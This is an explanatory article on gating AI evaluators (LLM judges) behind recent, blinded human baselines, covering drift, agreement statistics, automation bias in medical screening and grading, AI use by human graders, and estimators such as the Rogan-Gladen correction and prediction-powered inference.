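# Requiring a recent human baseline before AI evaluation is allowed

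## What the requirement is and what it is meant to prevent

An AI evaluator is an AI system that grades, scores or accepts work, such as essays, replies to customers, computer code or the output of other AI systems. Most are large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, and many papers call them LLM judges. A human-baseline requirement lets such a system evaluate work only while a recent, independent check by people shows that its judgments still match theirs.

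Suppose a company's AI assistant drafts 20,000 answers to customers each month. Staff could not read them all, so an AI evaluator marks each draft as acceptable or not. The company sends the acceptable drafts, and staff rewrite the rest. Under the requirement, the company may keep using the evaluator only if people have recently marked a sample of the drafts without seeing the AI's marks, and their marks were close enough to the AI's.

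AI evaluators became common in research within about two years. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an AI evaluator. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of all 2025 papers, or roughly a third of those with an AI evaluator, compared the AI's judgments with people's. Over the whole six years, 254 of the 679 papers with an AI evaluator did so. The cost of human evaluation does not explain all of the gap, because another 179 papers used both kinds of evaluation but reported no comparison. About three quarters of these had measured at least one criterion both ways.

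It is harder to tell what companies do. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), a survey conducted for an investment firm working with the software companies Notion and Vercel, covered 1,048 people who build AI products. It found that 41% used AI evaluators, 61% relied on manual review or informal "vibe checks", and 45% collected human preference feedback. About two thirds worked in organisations of fewer than 100 people, so the figures may not hold for large firms. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rate of AI evaluator use, 52%, for deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of several steps), but only 31 practitioners answered that question.

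### The parts of a gate

A gate is a rule that suspends the AI evaluator's authority unless a valid human baseline exists and the evaluator has passed it. The human baseline is the set of human judgments, made without sight of the AI's. A gate has five parts, shown here with invented figures for the company above:

- The human sample: graders mark 300 drafts, drawn at random from the current month's work.
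- The pass mark: the AI evaluator must accept at least 95% of the drafts that the graders accept and reject at least 80% of those that they reject. The company sets these numbers before anyone sees the results.
- The validity period: a pass lasts for three months, or for 80,000 drafts if business picks up.
- The change triggers: a new model version, a reworded grading prompt or a new product line ends the period early.
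- The consequence of failure: the evaluator loses its power to release drafts, and staff take over a reduced service until it passes a new check.

This requirement differs from having a person approve each decision. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had an agent recommend repairs to live computer systems, and engineers decided whether to carry out each one. Under a baseline requirement, no person reviews most of the AI's verdicts, so 300 marked drafts have to serve as evidence that it can be trusted on tens of thousands. Some teams in the same study combined the two approaches. Their AI evaluators sent low-confidence cases to experts, and the teams also drew a random sample of the high-confidence cases for continuing validation. Only the random sample serves as a baseline, because experts who see only doubtful cases learn nothing about the evaluator's confident mistakes.

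Monitoring is closer to a gate and is easily confused with one. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) draws on two and a half years of production data and describes repeated audits of the AI evaluator against independently reviewed human labels on live traffic. Such audits can supply the human sample, and they become a gate once someone has decided in advance what will happen after a bad result.

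Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) use "gate" in the same sense in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, but apply it to people. Researchers would have to show an auditor that they understand AI-written work they are responsible for, and development of that work would stop if they could not. Bodkin and colleagues contrast this with the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish on the automation of their own research. Neither company has proposed thresholds at which those figures would trigger limits.

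"Human baseline" also has a more common meaning, which is how well people perform a task, used as a yardstick for AI performance. For example, practitioners told Pan and colleagues that agents taking minutes to respond still beat human baselines tenfold. Under this requirement, the baseline is instead a set of human verdicts, used to check how closely the AI's verdicts follow them on the same items.

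### Three kinds of drift

A pass applies to the evaluator, the work and the graders as they were on the day of the check, and any of the three can change afterwards.

Evaluator drift is a change over time in how the AI evaluator scores the same item. In January the company's evaluator rejects a draft that states the refund period without linking to the policy. In March, after the provider updates the model, it accepts an identical draft. Sunkavalli (2026) measured this drift in *LLM Judges as Raters*, using student essays, twelve models and five version changes. All five changes shifted how severely the models marked by more than chance would explain, the largest by 133 points on the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The models ran on a hosted platform, so the shifts may come partly from the provider's surrounding software.

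Average scores can miss the worst cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) held a set of machine-learning research proposals fixed and changed only the version of the model that scored them. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, it gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the selection changed for a pipeline that kept the top 30%. The new version still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so a manager reading a few of them would not have noticed the problem. It also still distinguished good work from bad in code review, which is a reason for a pass to cover only the task tested. The direction of drift is also unpredictable. Moving from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 made the scores more lenient, although many people expect newer models to mark more harshly.

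In case drift, the evaluator stays the same but the cases it judges change. For example, the company starts to sell travel insurance, customers ask about exclusions and claims, and the old agreement figure was measured on a different mix of questions. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) define this as a fixed evaluator losing agreement with people because user behaviour, policies or the stream of cases has changed. They call it "judge drift", which is confusing because other papers use that term only for a change in the evaluator itself.

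Standard drift occurs when human graders change the standard they apply. For example, graders might pass a curt but correct draft in January, then reject similar drafts by June after a run of complaints. If the AI evaluator still grades as it did in January, it will agree with them less often. The company may well prefer the graders' new standard, in which case the evaluator needs new instructions. Sunkavalli notes that specialists in educational measurement had documented drift among human essay graders long before anyone gave the work to language models.

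A fall in agreement looks much the same whichever of these caused it, so telling them apart takes extra tests, such as having the evaluator re-score old items that have stored human grades. The cause is even harder to find with a dashboard that tracks only the AI's own scores. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that when the average drops, staff cannot tell whether the product got worse or the evaluator changed, and may roll back a healthy product or let a real fault through. If the evaluator has become more lenient, the average rises and no alert is triggered.

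### When one AI's judgments feed another

The requirement addresses part of a wider problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems when people cannot check all of the work or cannot judge it unaided. Bodkin and colleagues cite a definition for each difficulty. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The company with 20,000 drafts has only the first difficulty, because any competent employee could judge one draft but no team of reasonable size could judge them all. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight of AI research well before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

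An AI evaluator extends scarce human judgment to more work, but it also repeats its own mistakes across that work. Twenty human reviewers have different blind spots that partly cancel out, while a single model applies the same ones to every draft. Running the model several times does not help much. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made a model's marks more stable but did not bring them up to human accuracy. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI evaluators and found that two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly identical verdicts from run to run while clearly favouring the answer in a particular position on the page.

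The damage grows when another system uses the verdicts as input. Suppose the company trains the next version of its assistant on the drafts that the evaluator accepted. If the evaluator tends to accept fluent drafts that invent a policy, the new assistant learns to write more of them, and the evaluator accepts those too. The acceptance rate rises while the service gets worse. By then the error has also changed the mix of work to be judged, so a fault in the evaluator has caused case drift. Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw passed into a trained model may escape detection, and that removing it means training again. Li describes a related failure in quality monitoring, where the scores meant to certify the product come from an evaluator that has changed and can produce a confident report of a decline that never happened.

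### Measuring the match on 100 answers

Whether a gate stops any of this depends on what "match" means in the pass mark. Suppose graders and the AI evaluator have each marked the same 100 drafts, with this result:

| | AI accepts | AI rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| People reject | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the human and AI verdicts match. Here it is 90%, because both accepted 88 of the 100 drafts and both rejected 2. But the AI evaluator accepted 8 of the 10 drafts that people rejected. An evaluator that accepted every draft without reading it would also reach 90%, because people accepted 90 of the 100.

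Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. With A for the observed agreement and C for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

People accepted 90% of the drafts and the AI accepted 96%. Two markers choosing at random at those rates would both accept 0.90 × 0.96 of the drafts and both reject 0.10 × 0.04, so the agreement expected by chance, C, is 0.868. With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance, which is exactly what the evaluator that accepts everything gets.

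Sensitivity and specificity measure the AI evaluator's accuracy on good and bad items separately, using human judgment as the reference. Sensitivity is the share of good items it labels correctly, here 88 of 90, or 98%. Specificity is the share of bad items it labels correctly, here 2 of 10, or 20%. (Some papers count the bad item as the "positive" case, which swaps the two names.) This evaluator would meet a pass mark of 90% agreement but fall far short of the company's actual pass mark. If the same rates held for a whole month, about 1,600 of 2,000 bad drafts would reach customers. The evaluator would also report that 96% of drafts were acceptable when the true figure was 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects this bias by estimating the two rates from a human-labelled sample.

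The table is invented, but similar evaluators exist. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested how well leading models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The models correctly identified more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Kappa exposes the weakness in the table and weaknesses elsewhere. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers with expert human preferences, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement was 85% but kappa was only about 0.48. Part of that gap may come from ties, which their raw figure leaves out. However, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) explains that kappa is flawed as the only pass mark because it depends on how common bad items are. Take an evaluator that is right about 95% of good drafts and 95% of bad ones. Its kappa is 0.90 if half the drafts are bad, but 0.41 if 2% are. A company's evaluator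 could therefore fail the gate just because the company's assistant had improved. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the proportion of bad drafts, though they can still change if the new bad drafts are harder to spot than the old ones.

For marks on a scale, measures of correlation also ignore how harsh a marker is. The twelve models in Sunkavalli's study all correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on the 1,000-point scale. The choice of model could therefore decide whether a student near the pass line passes. Comparing two systems by their scores can produce errors even when agreement is very high. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), at agreement values of 0.90, tests on uncorrected AI ratings still found differences that did not exist. For most measures, the excess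 false findings disappeared only above 0.99.

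## Collecting human judgments that are independent of the AI

Agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity all take the human marks as correct. If the graders have leaned on the AI's verdicts, these figures come out too high, and an evaluator can pass a gate that it should fail. The marks therefore have to come from people who judged the work for themselves. For the company that drafts 20,000 answers a month, the procedure would run like this:

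1. Draw the items. A script picks 300 drafts at random from everything the evaluator judged that month, accepted and rejected alike. Nobody swaps out the dull or awkward ones.
2. Hide the verdict. The grading screen shows the customer's question, the draft and the written criteria. It leaves out the evaluator's mark and comments, and anything that would give the mark away, such as a queue sorted by score.
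3. Use two graders. Each marks every draft alone, and the system stores both marks before the graders talk to each other.
4. Settle disagreements. Where the two graders differ, a more senior colleague decides, also without seeing the AI's mark.
5. Mix in items of known status. The company adds 30 drafts that it already knows to be good or bad, and the graders cannot tell them from the rest. These drafts measure the graders and do not count towards the evaluator's result.
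6. Keep a record. It shows who marked each draft, when, how long it took and what software the grader had to hand.

The stored first marks show how often people agree with each other, which limits how closely anyone should expect an AI to match them. The order of the steps also matters. If a company saved money by sending the senior colleague only the drafts on which the graders and the AI disagreed, their agreement could only rise, because the colleague would sometimes change a human mark to match the AI's but would never review a draft on which both gave the same wrong mark.

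### A second look that missed most of the errors

Cervical smear screening is checked without blinding or items of known status. A screener examines each smear under a microscope for abnormal cells that could lead to cancer. eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, a part of the online edition of US federal regulations, requires a second review of at least 10% of the cases that screeners call negative. The laboratory must choose the cases at random, include some from patients at higher risk, and finish the review before it reports the results. The reviewer must be a supervisor or an experienced screener.

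Laboratories used these reviews to estimate what share of abnormal smears their screeners caught. Medical papers call this share sensitivity, but it corresponds to the specificity of the company's evaluator. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most US laboratories put the figure well above 95%, while large blinded studies consistently found about 80%. The paper attributes the gap to the second look, which caught only 30% of the missed smears at the lowest threshold, where any atypical cells count as abnormal, and none at higher thresholds.

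An example with round numbers shows why such a poor check could look reassuring. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 smears, of which 300 are abnormal. (In the laboratory that Renshaw and colleagues studied, screeners reported about 3% as abnormal.) The screeners catch 240 and miss 60, so they call 9,760 smears negative. A 10% sample of those contains 976 smears, about 6 of them abnormal. The sample has about 160 normal smears for every abnormal one, and the second reader knows that a colleague has already passed them all, so the reader has little reason to expect an abnormal one. At a 30% catch rate, the reader finds about 1.8 on average. The laboratory multiplies by ten, estimates that it missed about 18 smears instead of 60, and reports that it catches 93% of abnormal smears when it actually catches 80%.

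If the second look finds two missed smears, the laboratory cannot tell whether the sample held two or six, because nobody put any known abnormal smears in the pile. The same federal regulations require laboratories to run known positive and negative samples every day for tests that give a yes-or-no result, but the rule on second looks at smears does not.

A laboratory that knows how good its second reader is can correct the estimate. Renshaw and colleagues divide 100 by the second reader's catch rate, in per cent, and multiply the apparent miss rate by the result:

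real miss rate ≈ apparent miss rate × (100 / catch rate of the check).

If the check suggests that screeners miss 4% of abnormal smears, but the check itself finds only 30% of misses, the real miss rate is 4% × (100 / 30), or about 13%. (Adding the newly inferred misses to the total of abnormal smears as well brings it down to about 12%.)

To get that catch rate, the laboratory at the McGill University Health Center in Montreal did the quick look first, a method called rapid prescreening. Over 16 months, staff prescreened 51,792 routine smears, spending 45 to 90 seconds on each. They wrote "review" or "negative" on a worksheet and left no mark on the slide. A different person then screened the smear in full without knowing the first result. If both called it negative, that result was final. If either wanted a review, a pathologist decided.

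The prescreener saw all the smears, so the laboratory could count how many of the abnormal smears caught by the later full screen the prescreener had also flagged, and use that rate for the correction. It estimated that its full screening caught 85% of abnormal smears in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight, with individual screeners ranging from 64% to 100%. These figures are much closer to those from the blinded studies than to the usual claims. They may still be somewhat high, because the correction assumes that a prescreener catches the smears a colleague will miss as easily as those the colleague will catch. Some smears are probably hard for everyone, and a smear that both readers passed never reached a pathologist.

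*Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020) reports that by 1999 all laboratories in Wales were giving every negative smear a rapid second look, instead of re-reading a 10% sample at normal speed. At least two of them slipped known positive slides into the pile to see whether the second readers would notice.

The company can do the same with its 30 extra drafts. Suppose 20 of them are bad and the graders reject 16, a catch rate of 80%. If the graders also find that 4% of the drafts the AI accepted are bad, the real figure is nearer 5%. The faults in the planted drafts need to be as hard to spot as those in real ones. If an employee writes an obviously absurd refund policy into a good draft, every grader will spot it and the correction will be too small. Old drafts whose faults were noticed only after a customer complained are a better source.

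An evaluator's rejection rate is free to track and may expose a very bad evaluator, but it cannot replace the second look because it cannot show that a fairly good evaluator is good enough. Renshaw and colleagues tested this measure on the Montreal screeners by comparing the share of smears each called abnormal with the share of abnormal smears each caught. The correlation was 0.83 in the period when the laboratory caught 85% of abnormal smears, 0.28 when it caught 88%, and about zero in a subgroup chosen to average 95%. Each comparison covered only 11 to 15 people, but the reason they give applies generally. When screeners make few mistakes, other differences between them affect the totals far more than the mistakes do.

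### Checking only what the AI flagged

The smear regulations also require a supervisor to confirm every smear that a screener calls abnormal, but laboratories need to recheck only 10% of the negatives. This is sensible for patients, since an abnormal result leads to further tests. However, pooling all the checked cases to estimate accuracy produces what statisticians call verification bias, because abnormal results are overrepresented among them.

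The company could easily make this mistake. Its staff already rewrite every rejected draft, so noting whether the rejection was fair takes no extra work. Suppose they do this for all 800 drafts rejected in a month and also check 2% of the accepted ones. The evaluator is the one from the earlier table, and it lets most bad drafts through.

| | Whole month | Checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts that the AI rejected | 400 | 400 |
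| Bad drafts that the AI accepted | 1,600 | 32 |
| Good drafts that the AI rejected | 400 | 400 |
| Good drafts that the AI accepted | 17,600 | 352 |

People have now seen 432 bad drafts, and the AI rejected 400 of them. Dividing 400 by 432 gives a specificity of 93%, but over the whole month it was 20%. The reviewed drafts also understate sensitivity, at 47% instead of 98%. If staff had checked only the rejected drafts, they would have learned that half the rejections were wrong, but nothing about the 1,600 bad drafts that went to customers.

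The company can easily correct this if it recorded how it chose the drafts. People checked 1 in 50 accepted drafts, so each one counts as 50. The 32 bad ones then become 1,600, and the specificity returns to 20%. Checking extra rejected drafts can therefore be a good way to find enough bad ones, as long as someone applies the weights and the accepted drafts in the check are a random selection. The graders should also see accepted and rejected drafts in one shuffled pile, so that they don't know how the AI judged each one. Staff who rewrite rejected drafts already know this.

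### Graders who see the AI's answer

That knowledge can greatly change a person's judgment. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Some of the best measurements of it come from breast screening.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme to read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, they read the same 60 with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers caught a median of 71% of these unaided and 39% with the AI. An eye tracker showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second with the AI. The readers did better with the AI on its 14 false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of those cases, compared with 21% unaided.

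The study was small, the round with the AI always came second, and the researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was wrong on nearly half of them. The pattern is still worrying for a human baseline, because most of an evaluator's verdicts are acceptances, and a draft marked "acceptable", like a mammogram with nothing marked on it, gives the grader no reason to look harder. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial on the study by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients, which is close to a baseline requirement.

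Experience reduces the influence of wrong AI suggestions but doesn't always eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 46%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these percentages to real clinics, since the AI was simulated. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings strongly swayed inexperienced readers and had no effect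 on very experienced ones. But the readers in the study by Taib and colleagues had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed cancers that they had caught unaided. Experience may protect graders better from an AI's false alarms than from its failure to flag a problem.

Marking schoolwork is closer to what most AI evaluators do. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist labelled each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the right mark was easy to work out. For some teachers it was 8, so the proposal was too harsh, and for the others it was 2, so the proposal was too lenient. The researchers also randomly attributed the proposal to either a colleague or an AI.

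When the proposed mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the average error was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger with the AI label. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The label's effect on harsh proposals was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Choosing graders who are comfortable with AI is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

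The label had a modest effect compared with the error that remained under either label. The proposed mark was wrong by 3 points, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague still finished 1.4 points from the right mark in the harsh case and 1.9 in the lenient one. Goulas and colleagues say the teachers anchored strongly on the proposal. No group marked the exercise without a proposed mark, so the experiment cannot show how much of the error came from seeing one at all. But the result is a good reason to hide earlier human marks, as well as the AI's, from graders.

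Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether graders do better after questioning the AI about its answer. They recruited 192 people online, who knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Each person answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first guessed alone, then questioned an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and gave a final answer. The model's answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

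People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answer every time. On average, the odds they gave the model's answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. One likely reason they moved towards wrong answers is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. Half of the participants had read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This half moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions it got wrong, though their overall accuracy was not reliably higher. In a second experiment, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

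These participants were not experts in the subjects, and work that people cannot judge unaided needs other methods. When graders can judge a draft well on their own, a company has no reason to show them the AI's opinion first.

Some evidence suggests that people can also trust an AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that seeing them did not improve performance on average. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision when the mistaken first opinion came from an AI rather than a person, but they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found. So graders who see the AI's verdict may trust it too much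 or too little, depending on the task and on what they have heard about the system. Either way, their marks depend on the verdict, and the company cannot know in advance which error they will make.

### Graders who use AI themselves

Hiding the evaluator's verdict does not help if the grader pastes the draft into a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) adds that the tasks included evaluation and that internal rules prohibit ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors.

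Estimates of how many crowd workers use AI vary widely. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used it when asked to summarise scientific abstracts. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, said they used AI for open-ended questions. The newest direct measurement is lower. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025 and found that about 9% submitted answers they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this.

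The tasks, platforms and methods all differ, so the drop from a third or more to 9% does not show that the problem is becoming less common. Keystroke records also miss anyone who reads a chatbot's answer on another screen and types it out. The 9% scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher on the tasks than honest participants, so a company that keeps its highest-scoring graders may be selecting the ones who cheat.

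Fully automated participants are a separate problem and seem rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found very little sign of AI agents on most survey platforms. The exception was Mechanical Turk, where 16% of responses were flagged, but those probably came from scripted bots rather than AI agents.

Precautions do not always keep AI-generated responses out of human data. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers, most often to evaluate the output of AI models. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses, and 31 of the 44 had taken precautions beforehand, such as warnings, attention checks or blocking copy and paste. Most who noticed relied on an AI-like style or suspiciously fast work, and Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection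 is not yet feasible. AI use is even harder to detect when graders only click "accept" or "reject", because they leave no text to examine.

The damage from graders using a chatbot depends on how many marks it supplies. Suppose one draft in ten is bad, and the company's evaluator rejects 70% of the bad drafts and 2% of the good ones. Its specificity, the share of bad drafts it rejects, is 70%, so it should fail a test that requires 80%. In the worst case, the graders' chatbot makes exactly the same mistakes as the evaluator. If 9% of the human marks come from that chatbot, the measured specificity rises to 72% and the evaluator still fails. If 40% do, it rises to 81% and the evaluator passes. Cheating at the rates estimated for Mechanical Turk in 2023 could therefore reverse the result.

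The company is probably safest using its own trained staff, working in software without a chatbot. If it has to use online workers, it can require a typed sentence of explanation with each mark and log the keystrokes. It can also include, among its planted drafts, some that the evaluator has wrongly accepted. An honest grader will reject many of these, while someone copying from a similar model will tend to accept them. The company can also ask workers which tools they used, without punishing truthful answers. Nine of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use said that workers had told them voluntarily.

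## How many human judgments are needed and where to set the pass mark

Independent marks cost money, so the company has to decide how many to buy. Estimating what share of a month's drafts was good takes relatively few marks. Showing that the evaluator catches enough of the bad ones takes more, and ruling out a rare but serious mistake can take more than the company has drafts.

### Correcting the AI's pass rate

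Suppose the company has replaced the evaluator from the first table with a better one. The new evaluator accepts 95% of good drafts (its sensitivity) and rejects 85% of bad ones (its specificity). This month it accepted 80% of all drafts. That is not the share of good drafts, because the accepted pile contains some bad drafts and lacks some good ones:

AI pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

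Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (AI pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.80 = 81.25%. The correction is small because the evaluator's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Of all the month's drafts, it wrongly rejected 4.1% and wrongly accepted 2.8%. If only half the drafts were good, the same evaluator would accept 55%, and the raw figure would be 5 points too high.

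Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to AI evaluators. The company never knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. It estimates them from the drafts that people have marked, so the corrected rate has this variance:

variance = [P(1 − P)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/b + T² × Se(1 − Se)/g] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

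P is the AI pass rate and n is the number of drafts the AI marked. T is the corrected pass rate, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity. Among the drafts that people marked, g were good and b were bad. Only the term containing n shrinks as the AI marks more drafts.

Suppose people mark 200 drafts and find about 162 good and 38 bad. Even if the AI marked an unlimited number of drafts, the variance would be (0.00012 + 0.00019) / 0.64, or about 0.00049. Its square root is 0.022, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 4.3 points at 95% confidence. With 20,000 AI marks the margin is 4.4 points, one point narrower than the 5.4 points from the 200 human marks alone.

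For small samples, the paper adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when estimating each rate. In 10,000 simulated runs with 200 human labels, the resulting intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected AI pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

The divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. The new evaluator has a J of 0.80. The old one had a J of 0.18 because it accepted 98% of good drafts but rejected only 20% of bad ones. Correcting the old evaluator's pass rate with 200 human labels would leave a margin of error of about 15 points. Using the labels alone would leave a margin of about 4 points, so the company would do better to ignore the old evaluator.

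Even a much better evaluator may not improve the estimate. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected rate can be more precise than the same number of human labels alone, and at that level it is more precise only when about half the answers are good. At 90% each, it is more precise when between 17% and 83% are good, a range that excludes a company whose assistant gets nine drafts in ten right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven recent models against these thresholds, using people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers on Chatbot Arena. None was more precise than human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was more precise.

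### What an out-of-date baseline costs

The correction is accurate only if the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are up to date. Suppose the provider updates the model and specificity falls from 85% to 70%, while the share of good drafts stays at 81.25%. The evaluator now accepts 0.8125 × 0.95 + 0.1875 × 0.30, or 82.8%, of the drafts. If staff still use the old specificity, the formula estimates the share of good drafts as (0.828 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80, or about 84.8%.

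The month's 20,000 drafts still include 3,750 bad ones, but the evaluator now lets through about 1,125 of them, up from about 560. The company would therefore wrongly conclude that its assistant had improved by 3.5 points. A larger baseline of 2,000 human labels from before the update would not correct the error. It would reduce the margin to about 1.5 points and make the company more certain of the wrong figure.

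The formula still works when the share of good drafts changes, provided the evaluator treats good and bad drafts as it did before. If the assistant gets worse and only 70% of drafts are good, the evaluator accepts 71% of all drafts. Using the old sensitivity and specificity, the formula corrects this to exactly 70%. This works only if the new bad drafts are as easy to spot as the old ones.

### Getting more from the same labels

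The correction formula wastes information. It uses the 200 marked drafts to learn how the AI treats good and bad drafts, but ignores how many of the 200 were good. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that number directly. Suppose graders accept 161 of the 200 drafts (80.5%) and the AI accepts 158 of the same 200 (79%). Over the whole month, the AI accepted 80%. Its rate on the sample is a point lower than its rate on the month, so the sample was probably a slightly bad draw, and the company adds a point to the human figure:

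estimate = human rate on the sample + (AI rate on the month − AI rate on the sample) = 80.5% + (80% − 79%) = 81.5%.

This works however biased the AI is, because the bias appears in both AI rates and cancels out. It reduces the margin only if the AI's marks tend to rise and fall with the human ones. If the two are barely related, adding the full difference makes the estimate noisier. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the difference by a weight near 0 for a useless evaluator and 1 or a little less for a very good one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that with the best weight the estimate is never less precise than the human labels alone. But the company has to estimate that weight, and with few labels a poor estimate can cancel the gain in precision.

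Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula when samples are large. For the company's evaluator, their variance formulas give a margin of 3.6 points from 200 labels, or 3.4 with the best weight.

Stratified sampling reaches the same precision with simpler arithmetic. The company first sorts the month's drafts by the AI's verdict. The AI accepted 80%, so graders receive 160 accepted drafts and 40 rejected ones, shuffled together, with the verdicts hidden. The company then calculates the share of good drafts in each pile and averages the two, weighting the accepted pile at 80% and the rejected pile at 20%. About 96% of the accepted drafts are good, and about 20% of the rejected ones. Drafts within a pile are more alike than drafts across the whole month,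 so the same number of marks gives a more precise estimate. A simple random sample might contain 50 rejected drafts by chance and make the month look worse than it was.

| Method, with 200 human labels | Margin of error | Labels needed for that margin without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.4 points | 200 |
| Correction formula | 4.3 points | 312 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.6 points | 444 |
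| The same with the best weight (PPI++), or stratified sampling | 3.4 points | 512 |

The table assumes that the AI has marked so many drafts that its own sampling error no longer matters.

Evaluators that give scores rather than verdicts allow finer sorting. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) took sets of AI answers that people had already marked in full, hid the marks, and revealed only those for the answers each method selected. In the main comparisons, they sorted the answers into ten bands by AI score and sampled a quarter of the answers, drawing from each band in proportion to its size. Adding a correction in the style of prediction-powered inference then reduced the squared error by only another 1–5%, because sorting had already used most of the useful information in the scores.

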